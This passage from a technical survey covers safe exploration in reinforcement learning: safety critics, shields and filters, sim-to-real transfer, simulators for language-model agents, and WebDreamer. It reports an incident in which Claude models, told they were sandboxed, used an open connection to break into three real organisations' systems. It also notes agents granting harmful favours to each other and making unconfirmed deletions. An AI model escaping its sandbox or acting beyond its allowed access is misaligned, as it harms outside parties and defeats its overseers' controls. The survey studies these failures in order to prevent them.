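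*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a more direct penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of trap requests that ended in harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from agents helping less. This penalty requires the designer to specify the harm to be prevented, a requirement that relative reachability and AUP were designed to avoid.

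Another way to supply the missing knowledge is to label each tool with the kind of effect it has. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label every tool as computing, reading, writing or destructive, where destructive means that nobody can undo the effect. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may have read it, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox. A program can then check a record of the agent's actions for destructive calls that the user had not confirmed. Before training, a small language model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in one set of tests. Training on correct examples taught such models to ask first, but the habit carried over only partly to tools they had not seen.

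These labels are a very small hand-written world model, and an agent can use them without first having to break a vase. They are also as coarse as the unreachability penalty, since a tool that deletes files has the same label whether it deletes one draft or a company's archive.

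## Safety critics: learning to avoid failure without a model

Someone who knows what a tool does has to write its label, just as someone had to specify the water tank's flow rates. A *safety critic* replaces this hand-written knowledge with a score, learned from experience, that estimates how likely or how near failure is after a given action. When the agent acts, a filter can look up the score without simulating what would happen next.

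### Replacing the model with the next observation

The robot arm's reachability equation uses a model in one place, f(s, a), which gives the state that would follow each action. A learner that has just taken action a doesn't need f, because it has observed the next state s′. Fisac and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, used this to turn reachability into a form of Q-learning. Leaving out the discount, the update is

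$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}$$

Here ℓ(s) is the same margin as before, and a negative Q(s, a) means action a leads to failure even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A filter allows an action if its Q-value is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. This needs one quick calculation per action, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari shield had to simulate hundreds of runs before each move.

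In the corridor, let ℓ be +1 in cells 1 to 6 and −1 in cell 7, and suppose the critic starts with an optimistic score of +1 for every action. On the robot's first trip over the ice, only the action it takes in cell 6 gets a score of −1. The other action there keeps its +1, and the update uses the higher of the two scores, so cell 6 still counts as safe. As with ordinary Q-learning, the robot has to fall five times before driving right from cell 4 gets a negative score.

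A technique called *replay*, which stores past moves and repeats the updates on them, spreads the warning faster. The robot then needs only two falls if it turns its wheels a different way in cell 5 on the second trip, and three if it doesn't. It still has to try both actions in cells 5 and 6, because the stored data doesn't rule out that the untried action would save it.

A pessimistic critic starts with a score of −1 for every action. No action passes the filter at first, so the robot takes the action with the highest score and breaks ties at random. If its first run ends at the charger, replay raises the score of every move on that route to +1. The robot then always drives left and never falls, though it has no evidence that driving right is dangerous.

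| How the robot gets its scores | Falls before it avoids driving right from cell 4 |
|---|---|
| Optimistic start, one update per move | 5 |
| Optimistic start with replay | 2 or 3 |
| Pessimistic start with replay, first run reaches the charger | 0 |
| Calculated from a correct table of next cells | 0 |

A program with a correct table can apply the same update to every row before the robot moves. It marks cell 6, then cell 5, then driving right from cell 4. The pessimistic critic reaches the same result only through luck on its first run.

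A graded margin can also reduce the number of failures. If ℓ is the distance to a wall, a car that brakes 10 cm short of it gets a low score for its approach and can learn from the near miss. There are no near misses in the corridor, because the robot cannot return from cell 5.

### Training a critic to overestimate danger

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, made pessimism part of the training. Their critic Q_C estimates the probability of failure, so a high score now means danger. The only safety information it gets is a signal that says whether the agent has just failed. Training minimises

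$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \pi}[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

Here D is the stored experience, π is the current policy, and y is the usual learning target, calculated from the observed next state. The squared term fits the critic to the data. The term multiplied by α raises the critic's scores for actions the policy favours and lowers its scores for actions common in the data.

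For a critic stored as a table, setting the derivative to zero shows how large the change is:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where β(a | s) is the action's share of the data in state s. Suppose 20% of the recorded moves from cell 4 went right, and the policy now drives right 40% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the estimated risk of driving right rises by 0.5. The estimated risk of driving left falls by 0.125. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average, weighted by what the policy does, but it can underestimate the risk of a single action. An action with no data at all gets the highest possible score, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap at 1.

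The critic influences the agent in two ways. During training, the policy loses reward for actions with a high estimated risk. When the agent acts, it draws an action from its policy and draws again if the score is above a threshold ε. After 100 draws, it takes the action with the lowest score, even if that score is above ε. The threshold depends on the limit χ on the failure probability and on the failure rate V̂ in the previous round of training:

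$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V})$$

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5% and a recent failure rate of 2%, ε is 0.0003. If the recent rate exceeds the limit, ε is negative and no probability can be below it, so the agent always takes the draw that the critic rates least risky out of 100. This is a sensible response to too many failures, but it depends on the critic's ratings being accurate.

### A bound that exceeds 1

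Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of runs, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The fraction inside the brackets allows for the change in the policy. δ limits how much the policy can change in one update, and ε_C is the largest average difference, in any state, between the risk of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. More pessimism lowers the bound, and larger policy updates raise it.

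The bound is useful only if ε_C is far smaller than 2, the only general limit the paper gives for it, and nobody can calculate ε_C before the update. With ε_C at 2 and the experiments' settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the fraction inside the brackets is about 28, which adds about 2,800 to a bound on a probability. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate danger by 28 on average, but its scores cannot exceed 1. Under a further theorem, total failures grow with the square root of the amount of experience if designers tighten χ over time. A hundred times as much training would then bring ten times as many failures, but this result depends on the same bound.

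The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, where 25 steps inside a trap were fatal. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it and, in another task, keep a block within a boundary. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. They give the failure counts only as curves averaged over four training runs.

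Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α, the weight on pessimism, to 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. A hundredfold change should have mattered more if pessimism were responsible for the improvement. Some of the benefit may come from the repeated draws, though a rival method that also used a critic, with twenty networks to estimate uncertainty, had more failures early in training.

Even with χ set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues explain that the untrained network is inaccurate, and that an agent that learns about safety only from a failure signal has to fail a few times. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each.

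Giving the car 1,000 recorded transitions before training, each marked according to whether the car was in a trap, significantly reduced its failures. The critic still needed examples of danger, but the car no longer had to supply all of them during training.

### Where other critics get their practice

*Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning* (SQRL), from the same year, moves the failures to a separate stage. The agent first explores both safe and unsafe states to train its critic, then uses the critic to restrict its actions while it learns the target task. This makes sense if the first stage can take place where failure does little harm. Recovery RL adds a second policy used only to move the agent away from danger, so the policy that learns the task doesn't also have to learn to avoid danger.

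The *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* of 2024 also keeps the task and safety policies apart, but trains them at the same time on shared experience. Its main contribution is a reward for the safety policy. SMBPO, the method that protected walking robots with a large penalty, needs a bigger penalty the longer failure takes to follow an unsafe action. The 2024 filter avoids assuming a maximum delay by making the penalty grow with time. An agent that enters a failure state at step t receives

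$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 273 at step 100 and about 15,200 at step 500. Discounted back to the start of the run, both equal exactly 100. Before failing, the agent receives at most 1 point per step, which adds up to less than 100 after discounting. Every irrecoverable state therefore has a negative value, and every safe state has a positive one. A filter with a threshold of zero can separate them without knowing how many steps away the failure is.

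This separation requires an exact Q-function, and designers have to limit the length of each episode because the penalty grows without bound. The filter loses its guarantee when the learned values are wrong, so the paper proposes raising the threshold above zero until the filter is cautious enough. This works if the errors are small and the true values rise steadily away from danger, but someone has to test each threshold, and testing one that is too low may end in a failure. The filter kept a real soft robotic limb, whose physics would have been hard to write down, within a chosen region.

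### A critic against a critic with a wrong model

Avoiding a model can help when the available model is wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) compared two critics for a simulated four-legged robot. Both estimate whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. The *state critic* scores states, so it needs a model to predict the next state before it can score an action. The model here was the simulator with its standard settings. The *state-action critic* scores the present state and proposed action directly.

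The filter adjusts an action instead of choosing another one at random. It calculates how the score would change with each part of the action, such as the command to one joint, and collects these slopes in a vector a. If the original action u₀ would lower the score too much, the filter replaces it with

$$u^{\star} = u_0 + \frac{c - a^{\top}u_0}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\,a$$

Here c − aᵀu₀ is the shortfall, meaning how much the score has to improve. σ measures how much five separately trained critics disagree, and λ is a constant. If the action were a single number with a slope of 2 and a shortfall of 1, the filter would change it by almost exactly 0.5. For the state critic, the slopes also depend on the simulator, so a modelling error can make the filter push a joint in the wrong direction.

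Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. The state-action critic kept the robot upright more often there. In one recorded run, the filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily because the standard model predicted that the safety score would fall to about 0.5, while the score of the state that actually followed stayed near 1.

When frequent random noise disturbed the robot's actions, the state-action critic still did slightly better at low noise levels, but the critic with a model did better at high levels. Ju and colleagues suggest that the state-action critic is more sensitive to noise because it takes the action as an input. The comparison favours direct scoring when the model is wrong, but it doesn't show that direct scoring is better in general. It also tested a model that predicts only one step ahead, so it provides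 little evidence about filters that simulate a whole escape.

The critics worked best when their own horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the robot became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions and often did worse. Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, a method for predicting falls that labels only the end of each run as unsafe. Their critic predicted falls on flat ground about 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17.

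### What a perfect filter costs the learner

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter can block actions without stopping the learner from finding the best policy, provided the filter is perfect. A filter is perfect if it leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the largest possible safe set.

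The proof compares the best action the learner can propose with the best safe action:

$$\max_{a}\left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right\}$$

The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Any learning method that finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP can therefore find the best safe policy when the filter is in place. In cell 4 of the corridor, the filter replaces "right" with "left", so the learner gets the same result whichever of the two it proposes.

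This result resembles Alshiekh and colleagues' result for shields, but it also covers continuous states and actions. It assumes that every run starts in the safe set and that neither the dynamics nor the filter changes during training. Like the tank's shield, the filter has to stay on after training. If the filter were too strict and also blocked the harmless step down from cell 3, the learner would find the best policy among those it still allows, none of which reaches the charger.

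Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car with 40 or 72 sensor readings. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive quickly round a circle without crossing a wall. Both filters used the same critic and fallback policy, trained without a model of the dynamics using Fisac and colleagues' method. One filter used only the critic's score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permitted the action only if the car could slow almost to a stop without a violation.

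The filter that simulated ahead allowed no violations in either task over five training runs. The filter that used only the critic allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of the two unfiltered learners, one of which had an explicit limit on expected violations. Learners with either filter finished with rewards at least as high as those without one. On the circle task, the car learned fastest and earned the most reward with the filter that simulated ahead, probably because the filter prevented crashes that would have ended its practice runs.

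This is strong evidence that simulation adds protection, because it corrected errors in the same learned critic. But the simulator was also the test environment, so its predictions were exact, unlike those in Ju and colleagues' experiment. The violation counts also leave out the filter's training, during which a real car would need somewhere to make mistakes. That training took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task.

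### Learning what cannot be undone

A critic needs a failure signal, but ordinary recordings can also provide some useful evidence. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) proposed learning to estimate whether an agent can reverse an action, using the order of events. If a classifier can reliably tell which of two observations came first, the change between them probably happens in only one direction. For example, an intact vase always comes before a broken one, whereas an open door can come before or after a closed one.

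In the corridor, a robot that wanders between cells 3 and 4 records them in both orders, so the classifier learns that the robot can reverse this move. But cell 3 always comes before cell 2 in the recordings, and cell 4 always comes before cell 5. Without anyone defining failure, the robot can learn that neither of these moves is reversible. It would still have to drive onto the ice at least once to get the recording, and it would then treat the ice and the harmless step alike.

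The recordings must also come from varied behaviour. If the robot always drove straight to the charger, cell 4 would always come before cell 3, and a reversible move would look irreversible. Attainable utility preservation can distinguish more kinds of change because its auxiliary goals measure what the agent has gained or lost, but it needs experience with each goal.

### A person who blocks the first mistakes

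In *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017), a person supplies the missing knowledge by watching the agent during training and blocking catastrophic actions before they take effect. A classifier learns from these decisions and later takes over the blocking. In the corridor, the person could block "right" in cell 4 on the first run, so the robot would never have to fall.

The classifier's examples of danger are actions that the agent proposed but never carried out. This avoids the central problem of the critics above, but only because the person already has a world model and can predict what would happen. The classifier learns to copy the person's judgments without learning the reasons for them. A person who doesn't know that cell 5 is icy would let the robot drive onto it, and the classifier would learn that this is acceptable.

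The rarer the danger, the longer a person has to watch. Suppose an agent proposes a catastrophic action once in 10,000 steps, and the classifier needs 100 examples of such actions. The person then has to watch a million steps, which at one step per second takes more than eleven days without a break. The person also has to react before the action takes effect, which is easier with a program that can pause than with a robot that is already moving.

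### Whether learned models need fewer failures

Defenders of safety critics can reply that learned world models also need examples of failure. Nakamura and colleagues had to spill sweets on purpose, and latent shielding relied on visits to unsafe states. If both methods require failures, safety critics may seem preferable because they are simpler.

The reply is right about recognising failure. A network that classifies images as spills must be trained on pictures of spills, whether its output feeds a world model or a critic. Those pictures also have to stay in the training data. Ju and colleagues point out that failures become rare as a policy improves, so a critic trained on recent experience can lose its ability to recognise them. They store unsafe examples separately and use them for 80% of each training batch. A failure classifier attached to a world model could lose this ability in the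 same way.

But a world model also contains knowledge that doesn't depend on what counts as failure. Suppose somebody leaves wet paint in cell 2, and the robot must now stay out of it. A critic trained on falls will still score driving left from cell 3 as safe until it is trained on new failures. A program with the table of next cells can relabel cell 2 as a failure and recalculate every score before the robot moves.

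Replay makes this difference smaller. Many critics learn from stored records of the state, action and next state of each move. A program could relabel the records that end in cell 2 and retrain the critic without any new driving. For situations the robot has already met, the stored moves serve as a rough world model, even though the method is called model-free. They can't predict the result of an action the robot has never tried, whereas a model fitted to the same records might predict it correctly from similar situations.

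Unlike a critic that learns only from observed outcomes, an agent with a world model can also use a description of the danger, such as the Mars rovers' slope limit, before its first failure.

### A world model inside the policy

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its policy. This might seem to remove the distinction between critics and models, since a program could perhaps extract a competent agent's model and use it as a shield.

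A policy that only avoids failure doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In the corridor, "always drive left" is a perfect safety policy, but it would be equally perfect if cell 5 were solid ground or if the cliff began directly beyond cell 4, so nobody can tell from the policy which of these corridors the robot is in. The critic's scores give slightly more information, because driving right from cell 4 scores −1, but that score also fits several corridors. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many goals, because each additional goal rules out some of the worlds that would fit the agent's behaviour.

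Extraction needs only such an agent's first move towards each proposed goal, so nobody has to let the agent carry out the dangerous action. However, to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred slip to within half a percentage point, the formula requires an agent that succeeds at goals with about 800 sub-goals at 96% or more of the best attainable rate. Few agents are that reliable over so many stages, and a less reliable one could give the shield an estimate whose error is as large as the risk the shield is meant to prevent.

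Extracting a model also comes too late for safe exploration. An agent has to become competent before anyone can extract an accurate model from it, and by then it may already have made the mistakes the shield was supposed to prevent. Even for a fully trained agent, the guarantee doesn't cover environments where some changes can't be undone, such as a fall from a cliff or a broken vase.

Extraction could still help engineers inspect an agent before they use it in a new place. If the agent's choices imply that its wheels grip in cell 5, and the engineers know that the floor there is icy, they have a reason not to deploy it. But they can recognise the error only because they already have a model of the floor.

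## Training in a simulator and deploying without it

Engineers who know how slippery a floor is can build that knowledge into a simulator and train a model-free robot there, where its falls are only simulated. They then copy the finished policy onto the real robot without the simulator.

The safety of an agent deployed without its simulator depends on how closely the simulator matched reality. Roboticists call the difference between the two the *sim-to-real gap*. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) adds a stage between the simulator and the real world to narrow this gap.

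### Three stages for a walking robot

A four-legged robot has to cross a furnished room to a target without hitting anything. It has camera images and the distance and direction to the target, but no map.

In the first stage, Sim, the robot practises in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture. A *performance policy* learns to reach the target while a *backup policy* learns to stay clear of obstacles. The backup policy has a safety critic, trained with Fisac and colleagues' reachability form of Q-learning. The critic estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then moves as safely as it can. With a threshold of 10 cm, the backup policy takes over whenever the critic predicts a smaller gap.

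As in latent shielding, the shield is off at first and comes on gradually. The backup policy chooses many of the moves early on, and the performance policy slowly takes over.

The performance policy also receives a set of random numbers that stays fixed throughout each run. Training rewards it for taking recognisably different routes with different numbers, so it becomes a family of policies. One might pass to the left of a table and another to the right.

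The second stage, Lab, uses 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts. Hsu and colleagues simulated this stage too, despite its name, because they needed hundreds of rooms. The networks no longer change. A program adjusts only how often each member of the family is used, favouring those that do well, and the shield stays on throughout.

In the third stage, Real, the robot takes the policies and the critic into actual rooms, without the simulator.

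Both training stages helped. In three versions of a simpler simulated task, skipping Sim increased safety violations in Lab by 60%, 11% and 65%. Skipping Lab increased the share of unsuccessful runs at the end by 16%, 8% and 14%.

### A guarantee for new rooms

Hsu and colleagues use a *PAC-Bayes bound*, which limits how much worse the policies can do in new rooms than in the Lab rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

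$$R_{\text{new}} \ge R_{\text{Lab}} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

R_Lab is the average success rate in the N Lab rooms, and R_new is the expected success rate in new rooms of the same kind. P₀ and P are the distributions over the family of policies before and after Lab, and KL measures how far apart they are. The more Lab changes the distribution, the weaker the guarantee, because the policies may have adapted to the particular rooms used there.

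With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed rate would be 6.6 percentage points below the measured rate for 1,000 rooms and 19.5 points below it for 100, even if Lab changed nothing. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of the formula in their experiments, with the same δ.

| Outcome | Guaranteed | New simulated rooms | Real robot, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target safely | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
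| No collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

The real robot ran three times in each of ten rooms. It reached the target 23 times, collided four times and failed to finish three times. All three unfinished runs were in one cluttered room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle. The robot reached the target in that room when the threshold was set to 5 cm. It collided in 10 of 30 runs with SQRL, the earlier safety critic trained only on whether a failure had occurred, and in 17 with a family of policies but no shield.

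These results favour the new method, but they provide little evidence about whether the guarantee holds in reality. With 23 successes in 30 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 90%. The theorem also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. It accounts for an unlucky sample of rooms, but not for errors in how the simulator models the floor's grip. A guarantee of 70.8% also permits a collision in nearly three runs out of ten, which is far too many for a home with small children.

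### How simulator errors add up

Small errors in a simulator can build up over a run. Suppose a simulated robot and a real one start in the same state and follow the same policy, with the same random choices. As long as they are in the same state, the simulator gets the next state wrong with probability at most ε. The two runs still match after one step with probability at least 1 − ε, after two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The probability that they differ at some point within H steps is therefore at most

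$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H$$

| Steps H | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

If a simulated run succeeds, the matching real run can fail only if the two diverge. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of simulated runs of 100 steps, and ε is 0.01. The chance of divergence within 100 steps is then up to 63%, so the real failure rate is at most 1% + 63% = 64%. The actual rate may be far lower, since many errors are harmless, but simulated runs alone aren't enough to establish that. Hsu and colleagues' robot had up to 200 steps per run. To keep the risk of divergence below 5% over 200 steps, a simulator could be wrong at most once in about 3,900 steps.

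Some shields check Atari moves by forecasting 15 steps ahead in an emulator or a learned model. Each forecast starts from the agent's current state, so errors build up over only 15 steps. A policy's safety record in a simulator depends on whole runs, so the simulator's errors have much longer to build up.

The formula counts every difference as an error, however small. A simulated robot's position is nearly always off by a fraction of a millimetre, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. For continuous motion, the size of the errors matters more than their frequency.

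### Training across many simulators

Nobody knows the exact friction of a floor the robot has yet to visit, so *domain randomisation* trains one policy across many simulator settings, such as different levels of friction or different masses. A policy that copes with all of them is more likely to cope with the real one. Hsu and colleagues varied the furniture and the tilt of the camera.

However, averaging over the settings can hide a policy's failure in one of them. Suppose a car trains on ten simulated floors, one of them icy, and may collide in at most 10% of runs. A policy that always crashes on the icy floor and never on the others meets this limit, but the car will crash every time if the real floor is icy.

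As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for situations in which the simulators disagree. They start from a bound on the real cost of a policy π, where the cost might be one point per collision:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[D_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is a simulator setting, C_ξ is the expected total cost under that setting, and γ is the discount factor. D_ξ is the average distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the real one, over the states and actions of the simulated runs. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit. If γ is 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the predictions are off by 1 cm on average, the second term is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, so the prediction error could add almost one collision to the expected cost.

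Nobody can measure D_ξ without running the real robot. SPiDR therefore has n differently configured simulators predict the next state and adds up the variance of their predictions:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

Here s_{i,j} is the j-th component of the state simulator i predicts, such as position or speed, and λ is the weight of the penalty. When the car moves very slowly, all ten simulators predict nearly the same next position, so the penalty is close to zero. When it brakes hard at high speed, nine predict it will slow down and one predicts it will slide instead, so the penalty rises, and the car learns to slow down earlier.

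A proof by As and colleagues shows that a policy that keeps the penalised cost within the limit in simulation also keeps the real cost within it, if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. This condition fails if all the simulators make the same mistake. If none of the ten includes ice, they may all predict that the car will stop. The disagreement is then zero, so the penalty is zero for any value of λ.

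SPiDR's policies met the cost limit on two real robots without any further training. The robots were a remote-controlled race car, with five trials for each policy, and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots.

The penalty did little harm to performance. The race car even earned more reward with SPiDR, because the policies trained by ordinary domain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the target. The Go1 performed about as well with either method, and with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method for handling uncertain dynamics, it followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR also met the limit on the Go1 when the learning algorithm was PPO instead of SAC.

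There were few real trials, but they give better evidence of safe transfer than simulated tests would. In a further test, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car in a simulator that lacked some effects present in the test environment. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. Disagreement between training simulators can therefore help even when all of them leave something out, perhaps because the missing effects matter most at high speed, where the simulators also disagree most.

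SPiDR can also be too cautious. It discourages actions whose predicted outcomes differ between simulators, even if those actions are safe in reality, and if the penalty is large, there may be no policy that meets the limit. In that case, according to As and colleagues, the remedy is a better simulator or careful learning on the real system.

### Who can notice a mismatch

If the real floor is icier than any in training, a policy without a world model can't detect the mismatch. When the car skids, the policy outputs the action it learned for the car's new position and speed. It doesn't predict where the car will stop, so there is no prediction to compare with where the car actually stops.

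A shield that uses a model while the robot acts can compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the model rules out the water in the tank rising by 3 litres in a second, a single reading of such a rise contradicts it. A model that predicts probabilities takes more observations to contradict. Suppose the model behind a drone's shield puts the chance of a gust at 4% to 6% per move. One gust is consistent with that, but 20 gusts in 100 moves would happen less than once in 100,000 times if the model were right.

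Someone still has to build the check. For example, the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues doesn't count gusts during operation, so if its gust probabilities were wrong, it would keep enforcing a limit based on them.

Hsu and colleagues' robot is an intermediate case because its critic predicts a distance. If the critic predicts a gap of 20 cm and the robot hits a sofa even though the backup policy has taken over, the prediction or the backup policy was wrong. But this becomes clear only at the collision, and engineers can't tell from the score whether the floor, the camera or the critic itself was the cause.

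A model used at run time can also fail before anyone has time to react. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a planner for a four-legged robot that assumes disturbances of at most 0.5 m/s. In tests before the trials on the real robot, disturbances close to this limit and errors in the planner's model of how the robot walks sometimes added up to more than the limit, and the robot occasionally collided. The real robot then avoided all its obstacles with each of two walking controllers, one of which was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A policy trained in a simulator can therefore control the legs while a planner with a model decides where it is safe to walk.

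### Simulators for language-model agents

Agents built on language models work in terminals, browsers and phones, where they can do irreversible damage. *False Prophets* (2026) lists three reasons to train them in simulated environments: real ones are often expensive to set up, slow to reset, and unsafe to explore thoroughly.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) presents a language model that simulates an agent's environment. In a simulated terminal, the agent sends a command, and the model writes the output a real terminal would show, based on the command and the session so far. The model covers seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop operating systems, and tools that agents use through a standard interface called MCP.

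In a simulator, the agent's commands never run, so it can delete a simulated archive without losing a real file. A sandbox runs commands on an isolated computer, so it protects the outside world only if the isolation works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, told that they were in a simulation without internet access, used a connection left open by mistake and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

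The model's training had three stages. The first taught it general knowledge and how environments change in response to actions. The second trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning towards the next state. The third used reinforcement learning to reward accurate simulation, which was graded with both fixed rules and rubrics (lists of grading criteria).

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports better results than existing frontier models. It also tests the simulator's accuracy indirectly, by checking whether agents benefit from practising in it. Its developers simulated about 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and used them for reinforcement learning, which improved results on two agent benchmarks, Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench. This is good evidence that the practice was useful, but much weaker evidence that the simulator is right about rare, destructive commands. An agent can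 get better at ordinary tasks even if the simulator wrongly shows that a deleted folder can be restored.

Errors in how a simulator tracks files can be hard to spot. A real terminal usually prints nothing after a successful deletion, so a simulator that also prints nothing looks correct even if it has failed to record which files are gone. The error shows only when the agent later lists the folder or tries to open one of the deleted files.

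*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) addresses this by having the simulating model keep a structured record of the current state and look up rules reconstructed from recordings of real environments. The model's instructions also require it to reproduce real errors and failures instead of helping the agent. These measures should prevent a deleted file from reappearing. But if no recording shows what a particular command destroys, the model has to infer the damage from other evidence.

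Errors also build up over a long session, as they do for robots. If a simulated terminal gets 1% of its replies wrong, up to 63% of sessions with 100 commands contain at least one error, and later replies may depend on it. Language models that predict an agent's risks before it acts have a similar weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven of them on recorded tasks and found their safety predictions much less reliable several actions ahead than for the next action.

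## A computer-use agent whose actions are predicted before they run

A language model that imitates a terminal for training can also check a command before a real terminal runs it. Such a check is useful for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs and websites by clicking and typing, because they can't return to the earlier state after placing an order or sending an email.

### A language model that describes the next page

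*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts the results of its actions before taking them. It uses what a language model has already learned from text about the web, for example that clicking "Electronics" in an online shop opens a list of electronic products. The language model meets Moerland and colleagues' definition of a world model because anyone can describe a page and an action to it, in any order, and ask what would follow. The answer is a few sentences of text rather than a list of states with probabilities.

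At each step, WebDreamer works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a language model looks at a screenshot and describes what would change on the page.
3. To look further ahead, the model imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes its result too.
4. A language model scores each imagined run: 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages the scores of several runs for each action.
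5. The agent takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, an agent looking for a disk could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. Clicking "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8.

With GPT-4o as the world model, WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that chose its actions without simulating them. On a set of test websites, it completed 23.6%, compared with 17.6%. A third agent explored the test sites by clicking through them and reset them each time it went back, which isn't possible on a real shopping site. It completed 26.2% of the tasks but took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

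The written predictions seem to help. When Gu and colleagues had the model score each action directly, without first describing its result, the agent improved much less. But predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one. The model tended to propose useful next actions whether or not the predicted page offered them, so every simulated run began to look promising.

Gu and colleagues also trained a much smaller world model on 3.1 million interactions. A program clicked and typed on web pages roughly at random, and a language model described how each action changed the screenshot. On real websites, the small model was nearly as useful as GPT-4o. However, such a program rarely completes a purchase or closes an account, so its records probably contain few of the actions that matter most for safety.

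WebDreamer's scores measure progress on the task, not harm. Saving a password in a plain text file can score 1 if that is the quickest way to finish.

### Guards that judge an action without a forecast

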